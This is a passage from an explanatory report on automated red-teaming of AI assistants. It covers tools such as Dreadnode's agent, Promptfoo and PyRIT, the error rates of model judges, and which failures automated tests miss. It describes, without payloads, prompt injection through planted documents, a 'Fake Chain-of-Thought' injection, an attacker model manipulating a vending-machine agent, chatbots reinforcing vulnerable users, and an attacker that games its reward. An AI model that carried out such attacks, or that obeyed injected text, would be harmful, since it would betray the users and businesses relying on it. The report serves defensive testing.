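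Dreadnode's agent goes further by choosing the attacks. Its sample request names a method, but an unsure user can ask for a recommendation. The agent might suggest Crescendo for a model that resists single-message attacks, or attacks on tool use for an assistant that can take actions. Dheekonda and his co-authors acknowledge in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the agent can misinterpret a goal or choose a poor strategy. They say the operator can redirect it at every step, but a developer without red-team experience may not notice when it needs redirecting.

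Singapore's Starter Kit is mainly a guide to planning tests. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The developer identifies which risks apply, sets a pass mark for each, runs the tests and judges whether the results are good enough. IMDA recommends testing the whole application first, then examining parts such as the filters or the document search to find out why something failed. It does not set a universal pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that handles general enquiries.

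The tests themselves are gradually becoming available in Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source toolkit. When the kit came out in January 2026, Moonshot had one benchmark for harmful content and another for prompt injection, while several of Singapore's own benchmarks were still in development. For planted instructions, like those in the supplier's brochure, the kit referred users to a separate Microsoft benchmark that they might have to adapt. It listed no standard benchmark for data leaks because each application holds different sensitive data. The travel agency would get a sensible plan from the kit but would have to build many of the tests itself.

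| Form | Example | Expertise it removes | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | garak | Inventing attacks | Command-line skills, and separate tests for her own rules |
| Configuration file | Promptfoo | Writing attack code | A precise description of the product and its rules |
| Programming framework | PyRIT | Building each attack from nothing | Python, and knowledge of attack methods |
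| Hosted service | Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent | Much of the installation and upkeep | A choice of risks, and a safe connection to the test copy |
| Agent instructed in plain language | Dreadnode | Programming and much of the choice of method | Clear goals, and enough judgement to correct the agent |
| Public kit | Starter Kit and Project Moonshot | Planning a test from scratch | Pass marks, and test data for her application |

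A developer still needs to know the business with any of these packages. If she also has some technical skill, the configuration file probably suits her best, because it gives her an obvious place to write down her rules.

### Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout

Dreadnode published a case study in May 2026 to support its claim that an agent can reduce weeks of red teaming to hours. The target was Llama Scout, Meta's open model from April 2025. An operator described the objectives in ordinary language and wrote no code. The 68 goals came from Dreadnode's own collection on harmful content and unfair bias. The agent chose three adaptive attack methods and tried the goals in several forms, including unaltered text. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The software labelled 232 findings critical.

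*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* gives a headline success rate of about 85% without defining it. The figure matches the total of 573 findings divided by 674 attacks, but the share of attacks that worked was lower. The same results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, which gives a success rate of 59.5% for full jailbreaks alone and 62.5% with partial compliance included. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 findings came from attacks that Llama Scout refused. Exactly 152 findings have a severity of "low", so the platform seems to have counted some refusals as low-severity findings.

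The rates for the individual methods don't fit the headline figure either. Two methods scored 100% and the third 96%. If these were shares of attacks, the overall rate would be at least 96%. They may be shares of goals, but the paper doesn't specify.

Even 59.5% is a lot of failures to find in an afternoon. But Llama Scout was an easy target, since attacks reportedly succeeded 80% of the time when the software left the text of the goal unaltered. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do against a model with stronger defences. The paper also doesn't report how many findings a person confirmed, and one model both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

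The case study cannot show that the agent matches experts, because no experts attacked the same model for comparison. Dheekonda and his co-authors acknowledge that they did not formally compare the agent's choice of strategy with an expert's, and say that a full engagement would take days, not three hours. The case study does provide good evidence that the agent saved its operator a lot of programming.

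The case study is even less informative for the travel agency, because it tested a bare model and took its goals from a ready-made list. The agency's developer would have to write her own goals.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose technology it would build into Frontier, a platform for companies that run AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, and promised to keep it open source and continue supporting models from a range of providers.

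OpenAI has kept Promptfoo open source so far. The code repository lists it as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Agent Security Index found a release dated 25 October 2026 and code changes as recent as 9 November, and reports that the community edition is free for up to 10,000 probes a month. OpenAI's guide directs developers who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo and offers enterprise customers the managed service.

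The concern is that a model maker now owns a tool people use to test its rivals' models. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* notes that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, and that developers had adopted the tool on the understanding that no single vendor owned it. A TinyFish commentary points out that the default grader runs on GPT-5 and that OpenAI has announced no barrier between the open-source project and its commercial product. Neither source gives an example of a biased result.

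Promptfoo's tests could favor OpenAI's models unintentionally. If OpenAI trained its models on Promptfoo's attacks, those models would do better in Promptfoo's tests than against unfamiliar attacks, which would make comparisons with rivals' models misleading. OpenAI already trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it keeps internal, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Rivals could also train on Promptfoo's published attacks, but OpenAI would know about new ones first.

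The open licence is a partial safeguard. Anyone can inspect the published code, and if OpenAI neglected the project, other developers could continue it from a copy. But by default Promptfoo generates its attacks through a remote service, which those developers would not necessarily have access to. Promptfoo says attacks generated entirely on the user's own computer are generally of low quality with most models.

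Ownership matters much less to the travel agency than to a company choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's. The agency wants to find undue refunds, and a real finding is useful whoever owns the tool. The company choosing a model is comparing scores, so slight leniency towards one model could change its decision. It could check for this by having a third company's model regrade a sample of the replies and a person read the cases where the two graders disagree. Changing the model that writes the attacks is harder, because Promptfoo recommends staying with OpenAI and warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may disable accounts that generate harmful test cases.

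Dreadnode is also being bought, by the security company CrowdStrike, which announced the agreement on 3 November (CrowdStrike, 2026). CrowdStrike has less reason than OpenAI to favour a particular model, but it has a different conflict of interest. It plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for Falcon Guardian, a product that protects agents in use, so a long list of findings could help it sell that product.

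## How far an automated verdict can be trusted

Every finding in the travel agency's report depends on a judge's decision that a reply broke a rule, but judges sometimes flag harmless replies and miss real failures. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how often this happens, but they give the developer good reason to check each flag and to distrust any success rate that nobody has checked against a hand-labelled sample.

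### Four ways to judge an attempt

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which might count a reply as a refusal if it contains "I cannot". Such a rule needs little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four scanners, including garak and PyRIT, against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply that expressed willingness to produce unethical content. Another rule missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon.

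A classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard is trained on labelled examples to separate safe text from unsafe text. It can handle wording that no rule covers, but its categories are general, and it has no information about the agency's cancellation terms.

A language model with a rubric (written grading instructions) can take those terms into account and read a whole conversation, but it can also misapply the rubric. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the attack prompt requested two answers, one that refused and one that complied. The judge model flagged the harmful content in the second answer but classed the attack as failed because the first was a refusal. Even so, the two scanners that depended most on model judges were the most reliable. The scanner garak, which used mainly keyword rules, had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at 37%. These were late-2024 versions,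 so the results are weak evidence of how the tools perform now.

The last method is to check what the system actually did, for example with the script that looks up refunds in the payment records. If the script also checks whether the booking qualified, this is the most reliable method available, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the chat. It can still go wrong, for example if refunds go through overnight and the script runs after a minute. It also can't detect failures that consist only of words, such as a wrong answer about cancellation terms, so the agency needs a model judge as well.

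In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automatic quality check of their company's assistant, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, with a human reading of the transcripts. The automatic check caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch, and none of the 23 defects that the reader confirmed in a second batch, of 100 conversations. Many of the missed problems concerned the state of an order, such as an item in the cart that the customer hadn't added.

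The judge had often flagged these problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But its rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice, and the pass-or-fail signal didn't use the judge's scores. The low catch rate therefore largely results from design faults in one company's product, and other judges may do much better. The agency's developer can avoid this mistake by checking which output decides whether a test passes and by giving refunds their own criterion.

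### Why most findings can be wrong

Three numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. Precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. If the agency's tool makes 1,000 attempts and 20 of them produce real failures, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be expected to flag 18 real failures and 49 acceptable replies, a precision of about 27%.

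| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable reply | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 replies the judge flags are real failures, a precision of 27%, so nearly three quarters of its findings are false alarms. The judge is still right about 949 of the 1,000 replies, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as 95% accuracy. A judge that passed every reply would be right about 980 and catch none of the failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that a judge can look accurate when most answers are of one kind, even if it is poor at telling good answers from bad.

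Precision depends on the share of attempts that succeed. If half the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have had 95% precision. But if the developer fixes most of the faults, so that only two attempts in 1,000 succeed, the judge will still raise about 50 false alarms, and more than 95% of its findings will be wrong. She might conclude that her repairs had failed, or stop reading the reports.

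### Recovering the true rate

In this example the tool would report a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. The observed rate combines the real failures that the judge catches with the acceptable replies that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

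With the agency's numbers, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model judges.

Sensitivity and specificity both compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, so a person has to determine the correct verdicts for a sample of replies. The sample has to include replies the judge passed, because someone who reads only the flagged replies can calculate the judge's precision but can't find the failures it missed.

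When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. If the developer estimated specificity at 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would double to 4.3%. If she estimated it at 93%, the corrected rate would be negative, which is impossible. To measure specificity to within two percentage points, she would need to hand-label about 450 acceptable replies. Reading the 67 flagged conversations is less work and also shows her what to fix.

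The correction is more useful for comparing two models or two versions of a product, where failures may be common and the rates themselves matter, but it may not settle the comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies it to two experimental conditions and gets a range of −15 to +20 percentage points for the difference, so either condition could have the higher rate. Having the judge grade more replies can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the labelled sample. A larger labelled sample would narrow the range, but only if it represents the system under test.

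The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the coffee assistant's observed failure rate was zero, and scaling it up still gives zero.

### Model judges compared with people

*GuidedBench* (2025) provides the most encouraging evidence. Two experts independently labelled 700 randomly chosen replies to jailbreak attempts and agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. Three model judges agreed with the experts between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time, so on this sample they agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

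*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced subset, half harmful and half harmless, the judges averaged under 60% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and target. On undisguised requests, one judge scored 45% on replies from a small Llama model and 58% on replies from a larger Gemma model. Developers usually validate such judges on ordinary harmful and harmless text, but attacks can produce garbled or evasive replies unlike anything in the validation set.

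The two studies' results probably differ in large part because of how each chose its replies. *GuidedBench* used a random sample, which is likely to include many replies that are easy to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Its result therefore understates how well judges do over a whole test run, but it is closer to what a developer faces when she opens her list of findings, which are also replies that a judge has flagged. The study reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but swaps their percentages. If the counts are correct, 78% of the flagged replies were harmless.

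False alarms also accumulate when a tool makes many attempts at each goal. One method in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request, which gives it many chances to draw a harmless reply that the judge wrongly flags. On one target, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. Tools that use the judge's score to improve their next attempt may also get better at fooling the judge instead of the target. Using one model as both attacker and judge, as Dreadnode did, adds the risk that a single misreading of the goal affects both the attack and the verdict.

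Other studies find that a judge's reliability depends on the target model. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares two judges with human labels on conversations with five models. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini agreed especially poorly with people on replies from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two newer judges gave success rates for those two models that differed by about 30%. Language can matter too. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 94 of 311 Swahili replies, but no English ones, as invalid, meaning neither safe nor unsafe. The replies may be at fault rather than the judge, but a tool that silently counted "invalid" as a pass would make the Swahili results look better than they were.

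In the same study, people labeled 300 replies and marked 136 as unsafe, while GPT-4o marked 150. The totals are close, but they don't show whether the people and the model marked the same replies as unsafe.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison between targets can be invalid when the judge makes different kinds of errors on each. In their hypothetical example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it raises more false alarms on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and attack method. The same problem can arise when comparing the agency's assistant before and after a repair. If the repair makes the assistant apologise more, for example, the judge may flag fewer replies even though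 the assistant pays out just as often.

A second judge is only a partial safeguard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. So a developer who reads only the cases where two judges disagree will miss the mistakes they share.

Judges can also react to things that shouldn't matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organisation RAND that edits a reply and checks how the judge responds. Some edits reverse the correct verdict, while others only add blank lines, change the length or rephrase the text. None of the four judges tested was reliable on every benchmark. The researchers tested layout changes on three of the four benchmarks, and on two of them the judges did worst when only the layout changed. When the researchers edited 16 records of an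 AI agent's work so that each broke a rule, GPT-4o caught 14 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The researchers used only 10 to 16 original samples per benchmark, which is too few to rank the judges, but the results show that a developer should test the one she uses.

Even a judge that applies its rule perfectly can give a misleading verdict if the rule is badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of supposedly harmful requests and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a request has hardly failed, even if the success rate counts it as a failure.

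### From 26 findings to five attacks

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, measured the gap between findings and real attacks in a test of prompt injection. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that archives the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. The target was an agent built on GPT-4o-mini that could read files, send email and run commands. Some of its files contained planted instructions.

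The researchers counted a finding whenever a detection rule fired. They counted an attack as verified only if the agent read a planted instruction, a dangerous action immediately followed, and that action succeeded. One configuration produced 26 findings, of which 5, all of the same type, met this standard, a precision of 19%. Another configuration, which gave the search extra points for signs of success, produced 18 findings and no verified attacks.

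The five may be an undercount, since an attack would not qualify if the agent obeyed the planted instruction several steps later. The target was also a single small model from 2024, and most configurations ran only once, so 19% is not a typical precision for current tools. The verification method is more useful to the agency than that figure. The developer would check that the assistant opened the dishonest supplier's brochure, that an undue refund followed, and that the refund appeared in the payment records. To establish the cause more firmly, she could repeat the conversation without the brochure.

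### Why a test can pass today and fail tomorrow

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack can get different replies from the same assistant. The attacking model and the judge vary in the same way. A provider may also update the rented model without telling the agency.

Bhatt and colleagues ran one configuration five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The runs gave 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings. Someone who ran it only once could have thought the agent had many problems or none, depending on the seed.

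The largest study of this variation concerns attacks on a conventional computer system, not an AI application. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The server had three known weaknesses: a web shop open to database attacks, a guessable password and a file store that anyone could enter. The models exploited all three in very different numbers of runs:

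| Attacking model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 |

A team that ran GPT-4o-mini once would have had a 44% chance of missing at least one weakness, although all three were present every time. Qwen often stopped early, ending 52 runs as finished before it had exploited everything. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the variation within each model, because Claude ran with a more random setting than the others and Anthropic's service was overloaded during its runs. The overload produced 91 errors and cut short 39 runs. An early draft of the study counted these errors as safety refusals and reported that Claude had refused in 42% of cases. Erdem corrected this after reading the full logs. A packaged tool could make the same mistake and report that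 the agency's assistant resisted attacks that never reached it.

The remedy is to repeat the attack, and the number of repeats should depend on how often it worked before. Suppose a story about a bereavement won an undeserved refund in three of ten attempts. If the developer's repair had no effect, ten new attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so ten failed attempts are good evidence that something changed. If the story had worked only once in ten attempts, ten new attempts would all fail 35% of the time even with an ineffective repair, and the developer would need about 30 attempts for similar confidence.

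### A checking routine for the developer

None of the following steps requires red-team experience, though the agency's staff should help, because they know which refunds are legitimate.

1. Write down what counts as a failure, with a few examples on each side of the line. Have two people label the same 20 replies separately and discuss any disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations, they disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one of them had missed a real defect.
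2. Let the records decide wherever the assistant can act. For refunds, use the payment log and the booking, whatever the judge concludes from the chat.
3. Set aside attempts that didn't really happen, including timeouts, service errors and cases where the attacking model refused to attack. Report how many there were, and don't count them as passes.
4. Test the judge before relying on it. Take 20 acceptable replies and edit each so that it clearly breaks a rule, then make a second copy of each original with only the layout changed. The judge should flag the edited replies and pass the reformatted ones. If it misses several violations, rewrite the rubric or change the judge.
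5. Read every flagged conversation in full, or at least all the serious ones and a random sample of the rest. The share that turn out to be real failures is the precision.
6. Read a random sample of about 100 passes, drawn from every attack method and every language in the test. This can expose a judge that misses a lot, but not one that misses very little. In the worked example, a sample of that size would have an 80% chance of containing neither of the two missed failures.
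7. Repeat the confirmed attacks, both before and after the repair, and keep the number of successes and attempts for each.
8. Repeat the check of the judge whenever the assistant's model, the attack methods or the judge itself changes.

For the run of 1,000 attempts, steps 5 and 6 require reading 167 conversations, which takes about 14 hours at five minutes each. If the developer doesn't have the time, she should run fewer attempts and read them properly. Instead of a single rate, the report to the agency's owner should give the number of attempts run, the number the judge flagged, the number of those a person confirmed, and the number of passes a person checked.

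## Which failures automated tests find and which they miss

Automated tests miss many failures for reasons unrelated to the judge's accuracy. The judge can grade only the replies a test produces, using the criteria it was given.

The table sorts failures by what a tester needs in order to find them. Some limits on automated tests are fundamental, so better attacking models wouldn't remove them. Others come from weaknesses in today's models, or from default settings that a developer can change in an afternoon.

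| What finding the failure requires | Example | Main limit on automated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a known attack | An old jailbreak that works again after a model update | Few limits |
| Trying many variations | A gender bias that shows only across dozens of generated images | Few limits |
| Realising that the harm exists | A voice assistant that replies in the user's own voice | Principle, though broader criteria help |
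| Specialist knowledge | A chemical formula that few people would recognise as dangerous | Today's models |
| A long conversation or a vulnerable user | A chatbot that encourages a manic user a little more with each reply | Default settings for length; principle for effects on real people |
| Knowledge of a language or culture | A religious image that is ordinary in one country and taboo in another | Default settings for language; principle for whose standards apply |
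| Access to surrounding software and business rules | A video file that gets a server to reveal internal details | Default settings |
| An attacker willing to write the test | A self-harm test that the attacking model declines to write | Today's models and default settings |

### Known attacks and large numbers of variations

Automated tests work best on failures that someone has already found. When red teamers explored OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 with open-ended instructions, they found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, the company then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers' for some of these areas. A classifier checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it acceptably. Software can check every later version for these gaps with little effort,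 but people had to discover them first.

A fixed set of saved attacks is useful for tracking known risks, but adaptive attacks find more failures. The system in *CART* (2026) uses each failure to decide what to try next, and it found failures at a higher rate than the baseline on every target that had a baseline.

Software can also try far more variations than a person would by hand. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes Dreadnode's catalogue, which has more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways of altering a prompt. Pairing each method with each alteration gives over 20,000 ways to pursue a single goal, though most would be a waste of time against the travel agency.

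Some failures only show up when a test is repeated. Microsoft's red team tested an image generator for gender bias with prompts that did not specify gender, such as one describing a secretary talking to a boss. A single picture of a male boss would not establish bias, so Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Software could easily do the repetition, and probably much of the labelling.

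People once had a clear advantage in inventing new kinds of attack, but this advantage has weakened. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red, the company's internal attacking model, discovered an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought". Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, show how an attacker can use it through a search result, by planting text that imitates the target model's private reasoning and includes a made-up policy. The target then treats the text as a conclusion it has already reached. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red.

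However, GPT-Red invented a method for reaching a goal it was given. Each of its training scenarios came with a threat model that specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success.

### Harms that nobody named

Red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked, an ability that could be used for fraud. An automated test that graded transcripts would have missed this because nothing was wrong with the words, but a person listening to the replies would notice her own voice without being told to check for it. Once OpenAI knew about the problem, it built automated evaluations that detect departures from the preset voice.

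A participant found another unlisted failure at the second Generative Red Team event, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports of ways in which OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, departed from its documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participant, who had a background in policy research, noticed that the documentation was broad enough to cover legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes got it wrong or made it up. The organisers then changed the documentation to exclude this use. Ordinary legal questions would serve no purpose in an automated attack meant to extract forbidden content. CSET (2024), reporting on the event, concluded that an automation framework can't help its users decide which kinds of failure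 to test for.

This limit is partly inherent to automated testing, because a test needs some criterion for failure and no list of harms can include the ones nobody has thought of. Experts can't list those harms either, but they can notice an odd reply without being told to look for it.

Automated tests miss fewer failures when they use broader criteria. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a judge model score every conversation on 39 kinds of behaviour, only 13 of which concerned mental health, the subject of the study. The agency's developer could go further and have a model read a few hundred ordinary conversations and list anything that might surprise the owner. She would get many false alarms, and the list would still leave out any failure the model did not flag as surprising.

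Instructions that name a harm more precisely don't reliably make attacks more successful. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks aimed at people's autonomy succeeded 19.2% of the time when the instructions named only that broad area, and 15.3% when they named one specific harm within it. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. These rates don't measure the variety of harms found, so they don't show which instructions would find the most unexpected failures.

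Automated tests can miss a harm even when their classifier can detect it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) warns that an attacker trained on feedback from a typical content-safety classifier may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect other harms. The attacker is rewarded for any harm the classifier flags, so it has no incentive to look beyond the easiest one. The paper gives this as an illustration, not a measured result.

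### Failures that take expertise to recognise

Sometimes a tool produces a harmful reply that nobody recognises as harmful. At the DEF CON event, the judges had to decide, for example, whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. They consulted legal experts and looked up what they could. McGregor and colleagues think the judges could assess every report partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. A more varied group would have reported problems from more fields than the panel could cover.

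Microsoft's red team brought in subject experts for fields such as medicine, but evidence from 2026 is more favourable to software, at least in mental health. In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of chatbot replies. The correlation between a clinician's rating and the judge model's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same reply. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.) On this measure, the model could stand in for a clinician about as well as another clinician could.

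Neither correlation is high, so part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what counts as a concerning reply. The model also had help from three psychiatrists, who chose which of its scores were relevant to mental illness. The limit therefore seems to lie mostly in today's models, and it is shrinking in fields where experts have written down what to look for. It may grow in other fields. As models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous the models' answers are, according to OpenAI's paper on external red teaming.

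The travel agency needs more ordinary expertise. The colleague who handles cancellations knows that a tour operator's "flexible" fare becomes non-refundable 30 days before departure, but a model judge may not have that information.

### Long conversations and vulnerable users

One of Microsoft's red-teaming operations tested how a chatbot treats people in distress. Over several turns of conversation, the testers played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the case to argue that red teaming needs human emotional intelligence, and were working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests.

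Researchers have since automated much of the role-playing. Weilnhammer and colleagues had one model play users with five kinds of vulnerability, including depression, psychosis and mania, and six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. They ran each combination three times against nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns each. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, most quickly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Their replies to simulated users without a mental-health vulnerability were much less concerning.

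A test that sends single messages would miss much of this, because the replies often looked kind. Agreeing with someone and praising their plans is usually harmless, but over several turns it can reinforce a manic user's belief that he needs no sleep. This can happen without a jailbreak attempt. The simulated patients in *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) kept asking for reassurance in different words, as an anxious person might.

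Conversation length therefore depends largely on settings, but it is harder to know whether simulated users behave like real ones. The clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues considered only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial, which suggests the wording was realistic. But *SimAI* (2026), which also simulates vulnerable users, cautions that professionals' impressions of realism don't prove that the simulation reproduces what drives real patients' behaviour. The simulated users in the 810 conversations also had instructions to provoke a failure, so the results can't show how often real users encounter one.

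A ten-turn conversation is also very different from months of daily use. Finding out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier over several months requires following real people for that long, which neither software nor an expert role-playing for an afternoon can do. This limit applies in principle to all testing before launch.

### Language and culture

Testing in another language is now easy. Dreadnode's agent automatically translated some of its attacks and got Llama Scout to write a convincing bank phishing email that way. However, translation may not reveal many failures in widely used languages. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety behaviour transferred surprisingly well, even though the later stage of training that taught it used only English. Bullwinkel and colleagues left open whether this would hold for languages with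 less training data.

A translated test still uses the original definition of harm. The DEF CON judges had to deal with content, such as certain depictions of religious figures, that is illegal or taboo in one culture and legal or even celebrated in another. A test written for one country and translated for the other could flag the wrong replies in both. A model that knows a country's customs can help, so part of the limit lies in today's models. But if an application serves both countries, somebody still has to decide whose standards apply, however much the attacking model improves.

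### Surrounding software and business rules

Microsoft's red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media program, in a video-processing product. The testers scanned the services behind the product, then uploaded a crafted video file that could get the server to make requests inside the company's internal network. A tool that only sends chat messages would not find this. But an ordinary security scanner can flag outdated software, so the limit is what the red-teaming tool tests by default, not automation itself.

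Automated tests have more difficulty with attacks that combine several weaknesses. In another Microsoft operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of the product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. The testers wrote these prompts by hand, and each step depended on understanding the whole system. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform Dreadnode's agent at new chains of attack like this, as well as at long-horizon reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and attacks on new technologies that few people have tested. No formal comparison supports his list, but he helped build the agent and had little reason to understate its abilities.

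A person may also be needed to explain a failure. At DEF CON, a filter called WildGuard was supposed to block harmful requests to OLMo. While reading the reports, the organisers discovered that they had set it up more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a problem, the system asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, instead of sending a fixed refusal. Many of the reported failures reflected this setting. An automated tool could have produced the same jailbreaks, but its report might have listed them as failures of the model.

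A strong automated attacker can now get an AI agent to break business rules. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see what the agent did. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

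These failures closely resemble an undue refund at the travel agency. The vending-machine test is only one case, and the agency can't use GPT-Red, but the test suggests that software can attack business rules if someone supplies the goals, a description of the system and a realistic copy of it. Packaged tools supply none of these by default.

### When the attacking model refuses

Refusals like those Dheekonda saw in Dreadnode's agent can be very common. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure may not apply to current models, but newer models also refuse. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off the reasoning mode of GLM-4.7-Flash, their attacking model, because it led to refusals. Help Net Security reports that models with strong safety training decline to build tests for sensitive subjects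 such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons.

The missing tests are therefore likely to concern the most serious harms. Suppose a tool plans 30 tests on self-harm and the attacking model refuses to write 85% of them. If the target fails one such test in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure drops from 96% to roughly 40%. The report could still show hundreds of completed tests across all categories.

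This limit comes from today's models and the default choice of attacker, and both can change. *ADVERSA* trained its own attacking model on about 10,700 examples. That model still refused at times, and in conversations of up to ten rounds it sometimes drifted from its goal, because its training had covered only single messages. Switching to a more permissive model, as Dreadnode did, takes less effort. The agency is less exposed to this limit than most, because a model that won't discuss self-harm may still invent a sad story about a cancelled holiday.

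### What experts miss

Defenders of automated testing can reply that experts miss things too, and the DEF CON event is evidence of this. According to its documentation, OLMo suited all common uses, so participants had an enormous range of claims to disprove. But most of the hundreds of participants, who had similar training, tried to get past the content filter to obtain harmful output, and the vast majority of reports concerned that filter.

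The habit grew stronger when the organisers introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts and participants began to mass-produce jailbreaks. By the end of the first day, jailbreaks no longer qualified for these prizes. The participants had behaved rather like the attacker that learns to elicit only profanity, doing more of whatever earned the easiest reward.

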